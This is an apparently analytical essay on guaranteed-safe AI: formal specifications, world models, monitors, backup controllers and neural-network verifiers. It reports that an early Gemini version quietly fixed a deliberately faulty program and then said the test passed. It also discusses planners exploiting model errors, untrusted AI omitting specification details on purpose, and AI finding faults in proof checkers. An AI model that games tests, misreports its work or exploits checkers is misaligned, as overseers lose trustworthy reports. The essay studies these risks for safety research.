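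Those were short statements with planted errors. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had models write specifications for 581 programming-competition problems, then ran the specifications on test cases, including some that competitors had designed to break other people's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8% of the problems. An AI reviewer missed 26% of the failures that the test cases caught. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 wrote many more specifications that the checking tool could read than two other models did, but only about a third of them were correct.

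Even a good reviewer can miss faults in a long specification. If a reviewer has a 95% chance of catching each fault, independently of the others, the chance of catching all 20 faults in a specification is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Several rounds of review would help, as long as the reviewers don't all miss the same faults. People and models may complement each other. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) concluded that people should find the errors in generated specifications and models should repair them.

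### "Lies, damned lies, and proofs"

Some specialists doubt that a short, readable specification is always possible. "Lies, damned lies, and proofs", a January 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this case. It also warns, under the heading *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, about provers that exploit axioms and soundness bugs.

The essay describes how a proof about software can miss its purpose. People often misdefine a concept in a way that makes the proof trivial, for instance by assuming that a program always finishes. An AI system may also prove something about a simplified copy of the program. The essay reports that an early version of Gemini did something similar when asked to write a test for a deliberately faulty sorting program. It corrected the program first, then reported that the test had passed.

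The third problem is how much of the software's surroundings the statement should cover. A statement about a reactor's control software establishes little about safety unless it also covers the reactor. But each detail added lengthens the statement, which someone has to review, and that may be as hard as reviewing the original code. The grid specification grew this way, from one inequality to a set of rules about forecasts, customers, voltages and faults.

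This argument is strong against anyone who expects proofs to make human review unnecessary. It is weaker against a narrow specification, such as Dalrymple and colleagues' example of requiring a DNA synthesiser to refuse certain listed pathogens. The essay comes from people who work on verified software for AI security. They do not think the effort is hopeless, and they expect progress to come mainly from better ways of eliciting and validating specifications.

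One commenter on the essay writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, in the hope that any mistakes will be random and not manipulation. That precaution conflicts with the proponents' plan to have AI propose and criticise specifications. If an untrusted system left something out on purpose, the omission would be harder to find than an honest mistake, because the system could choose one that reviewers tend to miss.

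### Does every safety method have this problem?

Dalrymple and colleagues' most general reply is that most approaches to AI safety need a formal specification, or at least a formal account of what the system should optimise. They have a point, because a company that simply rewarded its grid controller for low flows on the lines would get the same blackout and have no written rule for a regulator to read and amend.

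The reply is less convincing as a comparison with human judgement. Judges at Level 1 could object to a blackout even if nobody had thought to forbid it, provided they saw the plan in time. Ammann hopes verified AI systems will be able to work in areas that now require human oversight at every step. If people withdraw that oversight because they trust the guarantee, they also remove the operator who would have noticed that the controller was about to disconnect the town.

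## What does a world model add that a proof contest does not have?

Even a complete safety specification relies on a world model to predict the effects of each action. A proof contest needs no such model, because a mathematical theorem does not have to match any physical fact.

Euclid proved that the angles of a triangle on a flat surface add up to 180 degrees. On the Earth's surface, a triangle that runs from the North Pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator, and back up to the pole has three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees. Euclid's proof is still valid, and a contest organiser could go on giving credit for it, but a navigator who applied the theorem to that triangle would be wrong by 90 degrees. Anyone who relies on a safety guarantee is like the navigator, because they need the proof's assumptions to be true of the world.

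### From no model to every possible world

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A learned simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature |
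| 3 | One or more probabilistic cause-and-effect models, perhaps written by AI, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world |

At Level 4, "sound" means that the simplified model includes everything the detailed physics allows, so a safety proof about the model also covers the real system. Level 5 comes closest to pure mathematics. It suits rules about outputs alone, such as a limit on motor commands. It doesn't suit a limit on the water in a tank, because in some possible worlds rain is falling into the tank.

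Engineers already build models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, where they know or control the surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will work for human users, economies or ecosystems, so a machine would have to learn or write those models. One system can combine a strict model of its sensors with a looser one of the people around it.

### How long a slightly wrong model stays useful

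No model of a physical system is exactly right, so a guarantee has to allow for error. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for this in a footnote. Suppose a proof shows that a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, meets the specification for n steps if the world model is right about every step. Suppose also that the model is wrong about each step with probability at most ε, whatever has happened before. Then it is right about the first step with probability at least 1 − ε, about the first two with probability at least (1 − ε)², and so on. If it is right about all n steps, the proof applies. Therefore:

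P(safe for n steps) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

The result is very sensitive to ε. The water tank's controller makes a decision every 10 seconds, so 1,000 steps take it less than three hours, and a year takes about 3.15 million:

| Error per step (ε) | 1,000 steps | One year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% | practically 0 |
| 0.000001 | 99.9% | 4% |

These figures are minimums, and the tank may well do better, because a model can be wrong in ways that do no harm. But they depend on the condition "whatever has happened before". If engineers know only the error rate of each step taken by itself, errors at different steps could fall in different runs, and the minimum drops to 1 − nε, which is zero for 1,000 steps and an ε of 0.001.

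### Which error rate belongs in the bound?

The bound is correct, but it is easy to use the wrong value for the model's error. Engineers usually measure that error by comparing the model's predictions with recorded data, which gives an average over the recorded situations. An AI system that searches for good plans may end up in quite different situations.

Suppose a system can choose among a million plans, all of which the world model rates as safe. The model is wrong about 100 of them, and those 100 unsafe plans also get the best scores. This is likely to happen because a plan can score higher by skipping precautions against a danger the model overlooks. A system that picks a plan at random has a 0.01% chance of picking an unsafe one. If it samples 10,000 plans at random and takes the best, the chance rises to 63%. If it examines all million, it always picks an unsafe plan.

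The model's average error is the same in all three cases, but its error on the plan the system chooses changes, and ε has to bound that error. The same selection effect makes false proofs common among accepted ones. A better proof checker would not help here, though, because all million proofs are valid.

### Planners that exploited their models

Researchers have known about this problem for years. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) cites earlier work, including a 2018 paper by Ha and Schmidhuber, that describes planning against a learned model as a kind of attack on it. In 2019, Boney and colleagues showed a case in which a planner's real results got worse as it kept searching, while its predicted results stayed good.

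Tian and colleagues measured how often this happens with current models. In one of their tasks, an agent has to get through a door in a wall. The planner samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 that the world model predicts will end closest to the goal, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats. After every round, the researchers ran the current plan in a simulator. The share of the 148 problems it solved peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking.

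The researchers traced the failures to an error in the training data. The recorded images showed the agent moving twice as far as the recorded positions did. The model learned both. Its error on ordinary test data looked normal, but it predicted only half the change in position that an action would cause. The planner found plans that depended on this mistake. When the researchers retrained the model on corrected positions, the success rate after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 82%.

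The model's predicted cost distinguished failed plans from successful ones about as well as chance, because the planner had already selected plans for low predicted cost.

Search does not find a serious error in every model. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8%, and in two of those it was zero. But engineers cannot tell from ordinary accuracy tests whether search will find a serious error in their model.

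Training a policy inside a learned model creates the same pressure as searching for a plan. *WoVR* (2026) warns that such training rewards a robot policy for exploiting the model's systematic errors, and for this reason *HaWMPO* (2026) adds a separate model to detect false predictions. In *PlayWorld* (2026), a world model trained on human demonstrations, which mostly show success, often predicted success where the robot would have failed. A policy trained inside this model learned to exploit the error, and its success rate on the real robot fell. A second model was trained on 30 hours of the robot's own play, which included missed grasps, slips and collisions. Training a policy in that model produced real success rates up to 65% higher than training in the first.

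All of these are learned simulators, which Dalrymple and colleagues place near the bottom of their ranking. The experiments are strong evidence against basing a guarantee on a Level 1 model. They do not show how often search would find errors in a model that experts had audited, though search could exploit any errors that remained.

### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's reply

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that nobody will soon be able to build an adequate world model for the AI dangers people worry about most. His first objection was that proofs concern symbols, and no engineered system comes with a proof of how it will behave in the physical world. The software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars had passed formal verification, but only against faults in the program itself. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so perfect software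 would still leave the other 80%.

Dickson's second objection was that scientists would have to simulate a new virus and the human body together over years to predict precisely what the virus would do to a person. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. His third objection was that even a perfect model needs data about the starting state. Researchers who mapped about a millionth of a human brain in 2024 produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and people still had to correct the map by hand.

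Steve Omohundro, who worked with Dalrymple and colleagues on their proposal, replied that engineers already do much better than Dickson suggests, building bridges that stand for many decades with models whose limits they understand. He added that the known laws of physics cover everything that happens under everyday conditions, and that a proof often needs no simulation. For example, if a weight is on a spring of stiffness k, and there is no friction or outside force, its total energy E stays constant. We can then prove, without calculating the motion, that the weight will never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point.

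For biology, Omohundro proposed a simpler proof, that a DNA synthesiser would refuse any sequence without a digital signature from an authority that had judged it safe. The proof would concern one machine and its cryptography, so it would not need a model of the human body.

This is a good answer, but it gives up part of the original promise, because people would still have to judge whether a sequence is harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a more ambitious system that would verify that the risk from any sequence stays below a set bound, using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Dickson's objection still applies to that system.

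The bridge example has a weakness too. Another participant in the exchange pointed out that design rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could probably make it do so while following the same rules. An AI system could cause a collapse without wanting one, just by searching for the cheapest design the rules allow. Omohundro agreed that present engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries. He proposed proofs that cover every action an adversary could take, but somebody would still have to put all of those actions into the model.

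Dickson partly criticized a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. He objected to guarantees of zero failures, but they also accept an upper limit on the probability of failure. This makes the task easier, but that limit still depends on a world model and its error rate.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models are possible. I find this only partly convincing, because a dangerous system needs to predict that one plan will work, while a guarantee has to rule out every harmful plan. The system's model of the world may also be in a form that no human can audit.

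### Allowing for everything that might happen

One remedy is for the world model to include a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting a single outcome, which computer scientists call *nondeterminism*. The verifier then has to prove that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set.

In the water tank example, suppose that rain may add 0 to 0.5 centimetres per second and that the gauge may read up to 5 centimetres low. If the gauge reads 175, the controller has to assume that the level is 180. With a limit of 200 and an interval of 10 seconds, it may add at most (200 − 180)/10 − 0.5 = 1.5 centimetres per second. The tank then stays within its limit for any rainfall and gauge error within those ranges. Search cannot exploit such an error, because the proof already covers the worst case.

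The guarantee requires the controller to act cautiously. If rain could add 3 centimetres per second, the same calculation gives −1, so the controller would have to drain the tank. The guarantee would not hold in a storm outside the assumed range.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour in this way, since a model of people that is both accurate and understandable may be impossible. That could work for a car, which can allow for a pedestrian walking in any direction at any plausible speed. It is much less promising for a chatbot, because a set of everything people might do with an answer would include harmful uses of almost any answer, and the verifier would reject nearly every answer.

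### Weighing several models

Another remedy, which Dalrymple and colleagues associate with Yoshua Bengio, is to keep many models and give each a probability based on the data. Suppose the evidence makes it 95% likely that the tank's hatch is closed and 5% likely that it is open and letting in rain. A flow of 2 centimetres per second from a level of 180 would meet the specification if only the most likely model were used. With both models, the risk of overflow is 5%, which is too high if the specification allows only 1%. A flow of 1.5 would be safe under either model.

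Exact calculation over all possible models is usually infeasible, so Bengio's approach trains a neural network to approximate the probabilities. The approximation should improve with more computation, but more computation does not help if the correct model is not among the candidates. If no model includes a faulty gauge, the combined estimate will leave out that risk. A planner that searches for low estimated risk will also favour plans whose risk has been underestimated.

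Using an *ensemble*, a small group of separately trained models, can help but does not catch every error. On the task with the wall, Tian and colleagues penalised plans on which five models disagreed, which raised success from 39% to 61%, compared with 82% from correcting the data. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, simulated a car on a slippery patch that made it go 1.5 times as fast as in training. The models in the ensemble made nearly the same wrong predictions, and the car crashed. These results show that agreement among models can be misleading, but they do not refute Bengio's approach, because an ensemble is a crude substitute for the distribution he proposes.

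### Monitors and backup controllers

Dalrymple and colleagues also want monitors that compare the world model's predictions with what happens while the system is running. If the two diverge, a trustworthy backup would take over, because switching the system off could be dangerous, as it would be with a moving car.

Such a monitor would catch some of the tank's problems. Suppose it is raining at 0.5 centimetres per second, and the controller starts at a level of 180 centimetres with a flow of 2 centimetres per second. After two seconds the model predicts 184 and the gauge reads 185, so the monitor closes the inlet. The rain alone would take another 30 seconds to fill the tank, which leaves time to open a drain. Suppose instead that there is no rain, but the gauge reads 5 centimetres low. The controller starts with a reading of 175 and permits 2.5 centimetres per second. After two seconds the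 model predicts 180 and the gauge reads 180, so the monitor detects no discrepancy and the tank still overflows.

The backup allows a stronger safety argument than the monitor does. Call a state *recoverable* if the backup could keep the system safe from there on. The system may take a proposed action only if it leads to a recoverable state, and otherwise the backup takes over. The backup's own actions always lead from one recoverable state to another. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one, however clever or badly motivated the planner is. Engineers need to predict only the result of the next action and the behaviour of the backup, which may be as simple as braking.

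In practice, a robot has to judge from imperfect data whether a state is recoverable. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this with a simulated ball that rolls through a maze with a block in it. A learned filter checked each action, and the ball braked if the filter refused. The researchers set the filter to accept about 2% of hazardous actions. They compared a filter that used the planner's own world model with one that used a separate network trained to recognise hazards:

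| | Planner's world model | Separate safety network |
|---|---|---|
| All hazardous actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 16% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 72% |

The first filter met its overall target but let through 15% of one kind of hazard. The block was visible in the camera images but missing from the world model's compressed version of them. An average error rate can hide this sort of gap, and search could exploit it. Mootz and colleagues derived their 2% bound for random actions. A safety guarantee would need the bound to cover actions that a planner proposes, and they leave that extension for future work.

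Other filters respond to unfamiliar situations. The filter in Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, treats unfamiliar predictions as unsafe and switches to a backup action, though it doesn't formally guarantee zero failures. Cao and Bansal's filter measures how far each prediction is from the next observation, and assumes a worse outcome when recent errors have been large. It steered the car away from the obstacle on the slippery patch. In a simulated robot-arm task, it failed far less often than two rival filters after the researchers disturbed the world model. Seo and colleagues' filter failed even less often, but the arm often stalled.

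Cao and Bansal prove a theorem about their method, but it limits only how often the model's error exceeds the margin they allow for. With their settings for the robot arm, that could happen on 30% of steps or more, including the step where it matters most. They acknowledge that the method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee.

A monitor also needs time to react and a safe state to return to. A ball can brake, for example, but nobody can take back harmful advice after someone has acted on it.

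### Shorter time horizons

The (1 − ε)ⁿ bound shrinks as n grows, so an obvious precaution is to keep n small. Dalrymple and colleagues propose letting a system run for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or go into a safe mode. The time limit also makes each proof easier.

Shorter periods do not reduce the total risk by themselves. If we divide the tank's year into blocks of 1,000 steps, each with a 99.9% guarantee, the guaranteed minimum probability for the whole year is still about 4%. Shorter periods help when people or machines use the time between blocks to measure the water level again, repair the gauge or correct the model. On the task with the wall, the agent solved 88% of the problems when it stopped each search after 10 rounds and could make a second plan from where the first had left it.

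A short horizon can also hide slow damage. A grid controller might pass every hourly check while running down the battery the town will need overnight. Requiring each period to end in a recoverable state would prevent this, but engineers would have to model the night as well to know which states are recoverable.

### Does every safety method need a world model?

Dalrymple and colleagues defend world models much as they defend specifications. They argue that every method of making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model only makes those beliefs explicit. They also argue that if nobody can model the world well enough to guarantee that a system meets its specification, then presumably nobody can ensure this by other means either.

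The first part is right. A company that tests a chatbot and then releases it assumes its users will resemble its testers, even if nobody has written this down.

The second part shows only that nobody else can offer a guarantee. A system may still be reasonably safe without one if people introduce it gradually and correct mistakes while they are small. That approach also depends on beliefs, chiefly that early mistakes will be noticeable and reversible, but it doesn't require anyone to foresee every mistake.

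## Is the verifier of an AI system as hard to fool as a proof checker?

Some verifiers for AI systems could be about as hard to fool as the kernel of a proof assistant, because both check finished proofs. But guaranteed-safe AI may also need verifiers that analyse a neural network directly or bound the probability of harm. These tasks usually take much more code, and existing neural-network verifiers have made errors.

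### Which verifiers are strong enough?

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of their guarantees:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Tests, which become more standardised and more varied at each level |
| 4–5 | An automated search for inputs that cause failures; at Level 5 it also uses the system's internal states |
| 6–7 | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever; at Level 7 it starts where trouble is most likely |
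| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much the search has not yet covered |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They consider only Levels 8, 9 and 10 enough for a strong guarantee. A Level 7 search will reach every situation eventually, but nobody knows after a week how much is left to search. A Level 8 verifier might establish that the situations it has not checked have a total probability of at most 0.1%. If it has found no failures, the probability of failure is then at most 0.1%, even if every remaining situation leads to failure.

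The definition of guaranteed-safe AI is looser than this, since it also accepts guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited computation. Such guarantees are little help to someone who has to decide today whether to let a system act.

### A few hundred lines of code

Dalrymple and colleagues think Level 9 is enough if the guarantee is a formal proof, because people would then need to trust only the checker, as with a proof assistant. They compare a proof to a needle in a haystack, hard to find but easy to recognise, and estimate that the checker would be a few hundred lines of human-written code.

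Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, give the example of Metamath, a proof assistant whose checker is only 300 lines of Python. They would let AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker.

This is a strong argument for small checkers. Several of Lean's kernel bugs occurred in its built-in arithmetic and inductive types, and Metamath's checker has neither. But to get permission to act, an AI system only needs a checker to accept a false proof, and both Lean's and Rocq's have done so. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore go too far when they reassure readers that, however intelligent a system is, "it cannot prove a mathematical falsehood".

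People also have to trust more than those few hundred lines. The checker runs on a Python interpreter, a far larger program, which in turn runs on an operating system and a processor. For a proof about software, people also have to trust someone's definition, in logic, of what each instruction of the programming language does.

### Three different jobs

| Job | What the verifier receives | What people have to trust |
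|---|---|---|
| Checking a proof about an AI system's output | A plan or program with a finished proof | A small checker |
| Verifying a neural network | The network and a property it should have | Usually the whole analysis program |
| Bounding a probability | A system and a world model with probabilities | The whole calculation, unless it produces a proof |

Checking a proof about an output is the only kind of verification that closely resembles a proof contest. For example, an AI system might propose an hour's pumping schedule for the water tank and attach a proof that the level stays below the limit. If the proof is invalid, the schedule does not run.

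This may be too slow for a network that steers a car many times a second. Engineers would prefer to prove once that the network behaves well on every possible input.

### How to verify a neural network

A typical network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results, replaces any negative totals with zero (a step called ReLU), and repeats this over many layers. A verifier has to prove something about every input within a range, and there are far too many inputs to test.

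Suppose we want to prove that a tiny network computing y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) never outputs more than 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Each term is between 0 and 1, so adding their separate bounds gives only y ≤ 2. The verifier gets a tighter bound by splitting the range in two. If x ≤ 0, the first term is 0 and the second is at most 1. If x ≥ 0, the second term is 0 and the first is at most 1. In both cases, y ≤ 1. The leading tools use more refined versions of this method and run on graphics processors to handle large numbers of cases.

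The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers normally run networks in *floating point*, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each step. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 comes out as 100,000,000. The order of a sum can therefore change its result:

- (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would prove that the answer is 1 in both cases. Different machines may add the same numbers in different orders, so a network could behave as proved on one machine and differently on another. Rounding errors are usually tiny, but someone could deliberately build a network in which these errors trigger unsafe behaviour.

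The verifier's own calculations can also round the wrong way and turn a true upper bound of 1.0000001 into 1. Careful designers prevent this by making the verifier round upper bounds up and lower bounds down.

### Errors in the verification competition

Researchers compare these tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers do not know the right answer to most problems, so they accept a "safe" verdict unless another tool finds a counterexample, an input for which the network violates the required property.

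According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, rounding caused a new problem that year. The same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and not on another. The organisers therefore scored the results twice. The strict score counted only counterexamples that worked exactly on their own machines, and the tolerant score allowed a margin of one millionth. These are the results for the main benchmarks:

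| Tool | Correct (tolerant) | Wrong (strict) | Wrong (tolerant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,425 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 2,090 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,854 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,082 | 0 | 19 |
| SobolBox | 1,057 | 55 | 437 |

The wrong answers include claims of a violation without a valid counterexample. SobolBox made most of the errors, but it only samples inputs, and its developer calls its "safe" verdicts unsound. Under tolerant scoring, the other six tools gave 58 wrong answers out of about 11,700, or about one in 200. Some of these may not be real errors, because an input that comes within a millionth of breaking a rule might not break it.

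The choice of scoring can change which tool wins. On one set of 200 image-recognition problems, NNV came first under strict scoring with 190 "safe" verdicts. Under tolerant scoring, 19 of those verdicts were wrong and NNV came last. One of NNV's methods for larger networks gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors.

A false "safe" verdict goes unnoticed if no other tool finds the counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for such verdicts with 26 networks that contain 206 known counterexamples. It trains the networks to give wrong answers at chosen points and right answers almost everywhere else. Most verifiers start with a quick search for counterexamples. The training makes that search likely to fail, so the verifiers have to carry out the full analysis.

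The 2025 competition included 50 problems of this kind, all with a counterexample. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 but wrongly judged 12 problems safe, and CORA found none and wrongly judged 18 safe. Strict scoring gave credit for these 30 wrong verdicts, even though it also credited α,β-CROWN with counterexamples to the same problems. Tolerant scoring penalised all of those verdicts.

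α,β-CROWN's perfect score is encouraging, though its own team proposed the benchmark. Even on 50 randomly chosen problems, a perfect score would show with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 6%. Another benchmark used 100 networks that encode logic puzzles with known answers. None of the tools except SobolBox gave a wrong answer there, although some left many problems unsolved. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) used SoundnessBench again and added a residual network, in which some signals skip layers.

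The scoring rule would be far too lenient for a safety guarantee. With 10 points for a right answer and −150 for a wrong one, a tool gains points on average by answering whenever it has more than a 93.75% chance of being right. It would be better to require a proof with every "safe" verdict, which Kaulen and colleagues name as a long-term goal. A separate, simpler program could then check the proof, and people would no longer have to trust the whole tool, which can currently include commercial software such as MATLAB or the optimiser Gurobi.

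Network size is another limit. This kind of verification is realistic for a small controller but not yet for a large language model. α,β-CROWN settled 63 of 69 problems about networks that predict settings for a power system, including whether line flows and voltages stay within limits. On two small vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, it settled 62.5% of problems. Those transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, while LongCat-Flash-Prover has 560 billion.

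### Bounding a probability

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to test the system. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without trouble and conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. This is weak evidence, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. Establishing that rate with 95% confidence would take about 3 million miles without a failure, and establishing a rate of one in a billion miles would take about 3 billion. The estimate also applies after the test only if road conditions stay the same.

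A verifier can instead calculate a bound from the world model. One method gives every state a danger score. The score must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then no more than the starting state's score.

For example, suppose a battery holds 100 units and is equally likely to gain or lose one unit each hour. We want to know the chance that it runs empty before it is full. The score is 1 minus the fraction of charge, so it is 1 when the battery is empty. A gain and a loss change the score by equal amounts, so on average it stays the same. A battery that starts with 90 units has a score of 0.1, so its chance of running empty first is at most 10%.

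Such a score is a *certificate* because a separate program can check it, even though it may be hard to find. For complicated systems, Ammann hopes to train neural networks to serve as certificates, with a checker that "stays small and trusted". But checking that a neural network meets the conditions in every state requires neural-network verification. VNN-COMP 2025 included 12 problems about neural safety certificates for simple control tasks. α,β-CROWN answered all 12 correctly, while CORA got 11 right and one wrong. A checker for neural certificates could therefore be much larger than a few hundred lines, unless the neural-network verifier also produces a proof.

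### Replacing the network with ordinary code

Tegmark and Omohundro propose verifying conventional programs instead of neural networks. They argue that networks are exceptionally good at learning, but that ordinary code can run just as efficiently once the learning is done. An AI system would extract what a trained network has learned, rewrite it as a conventional program, and prove that the program meets its specification. Only the program would be deployed, not the network.

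In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small success. He and a colleague trained a network to add binary numbers, and an automated tool turned what the network had learned into a Python program. They used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set.

With this approach, the verifier is again checking proofs, and nobody has to trust the extraction tool. If the tool misreads the network, the resulting program may be useless, but any valid proof still applies to that program.

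This is hard to do for a large model. Addition has a short algorithm and an exact specification, but most of what a language model does has neither. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI system might need at least human-level intelligence to turn all its own knowledge into code, and by then it could be too late. So they also suggest having a second AI system study the first from outside.

Tegmark expects most of a language model's parameters to store facts, which engineers could move into a database, leaving a much smaller algorithm to verify. But safety can depend on the facts too. A proof about an AI medical adviser's code would not reveal that its database lists a dangerous combination of drugs as safe.

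### A small checker or a fast one?

In his thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme, Ammann also wants checking to be fast enough for large numbers of AI agents. Many checks would run at once, close to the model that generates the proofs and perhaps on the same machines, so that agents don't have to wait for a single kernel. This makes it harder to keep the checker small and trusted.

Many copies of a small checker can work on separate proofs in parallel, so the checker need not grow, but the code that coordinates the copies can introduce errors. In Ammann's plan, each agent works on its own copy of a shared database, the system merges the copies later, and a new fact does not trigger a recheck of everything else. Suppose one agent proves that a plan keeps a power line within its rating of 120 megawatts, while another agent corrects the rating to 100. Each copy is consistent, but after the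 merge the theorem may be false. The software has to detect that the proof depended on the old rating, so the code that does this also belongs to the trusted base.

Lean has had similar problems. One of its August kernel bugs came from reusing stored results, and some earlier exploits worked only if untrusted code ran in the same process as the kernel.

The obvious solution is to use two checkers. A fast one would guide the search for proofs, and a small one on a separate machine would recheck the complete proof before the system may act. An error in the fast checker would then waste time but would not allow the system to act. This arrangement fits Ammann's thesis, which cites small trusted kernels as work to build on. However, the final check must keep up with the system's decisions, and training on the fast checker's verdicts could still teach a model to exploit that checker's faults.

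### What the proofs about lean-zip left out

A case from April 2026 shows what can go wrong even when the proofs are right. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the program. The author removed the theorems and documentation, so that the AI model Claude would not know anyone had verified the code, and asked it to look for faults. Claude set up 16 programs that fed altered files to lean-zip for about 19 hours. In more than 105 million runs they found no memory faults in the verified code, but they did lead to two bugs elsewhere.

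One bug was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. If n is close to the largest number the machine can represent, the sum wraps around to a small number, like an odometer returning to zero. The runtime could therefore reserve 23 bytes and then try to read far more data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this.

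The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which had no specification and no proofs. It used a file's stated size without checking it, so a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

This is good evidence for verification, since the proved code survived a severe test. But a malicious file could still have crashed the program for a user who relied on the theorem. The theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, and an attacker can send any file. Better proof checking would not have caught either bug. The runtime needed its own proof or more testing, and the archive reader needed a specification.

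### Is this the system that passed?

Even a complete proof is useless if it is about a different system. Ammann raises this problem for regulators and companies that have to rely on someone else's verification. They need good reason to believe the proof is about the system in front of them.

For software, a cryptographic fingerprint helps confirm that the installed program is the one that passed verification. The fingerprint is a short code that in practice changes whenever the file changes. The certificate includes the verified program's fingerprint, and the machine checks the installed program against it before running it. Tegmark and Omohundro go further and propose hardware that would run only code with a valid proof, and would erase its secret keys if it detected tampering.

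The certificate would have to specify the precision of the arithmetic and the order of the operations as well as a fingerprint of the neural network's weights, because the same weights can produce different outputs on different hardware. Otherwise, the proof would have to cover every order the hardware might use. Companies often round a model's weights to save memory before releasing it, and the rounded model would need a new proof. Hardware can also fail, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

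### Adding up the risks

Some simple arithmetic shows how much these other parts matter. Suppose a verifier proves that a system's probability of causing harm is at most one in a billion, but there is a one in ten thousand chance that the verifier is wrong. Harm can occur either although the verifier is right or because it is wrong, so:

P(harm) ≤ 0.000000001 + 0.0001 = 0.000100001

The overall bound is about one in ten thousand. A better proof, with a bound of one in a trillion, would barely change it. If there is also a one in a thousand chance that the installed system is not the one that passed, the overall bound rises to about one in 900.

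These are upper limits, and the real risk may be much lower, because a system can be safe even if its proof is invalid. But counting on that would be unwise if training has rewarded the system for finding faults in the checker.

Even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error would be hard to establish for a verifier. Establishing it with 95% confidence would require the verifier to make no errors on about 30,000 randomly chosen test cases with known answers, and an AI system looking for faults would not choose its proofs at random. The errors could also occur together. If one in ten thousand is the chance that the verifier has a fault the AI system can find, then most likely there is no such fault and all the verifier's approvals are sound, but a fault would put every system it has approved in doubt at once.

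## Which safeguards from proof contests would carry over?

Contest organisers have spent years stopping untrusted provers from exploiting a checker, and most of the safeguards they built for this would also work in a guaranteed-safe AI system. Their safeguards for theorem statements are weaker, and they have never needed any for a world model.

### Listing what a proof assumes

The simplest safeguard is Lean's `#print axioms` command, which reports a gap in a theorem's proof, or in any theorem it relies on, as an extra axiom called `sorryAx`. Lean's manual recommends the command because the editor marks a theorem as successful even if it relies on an unfinished one.

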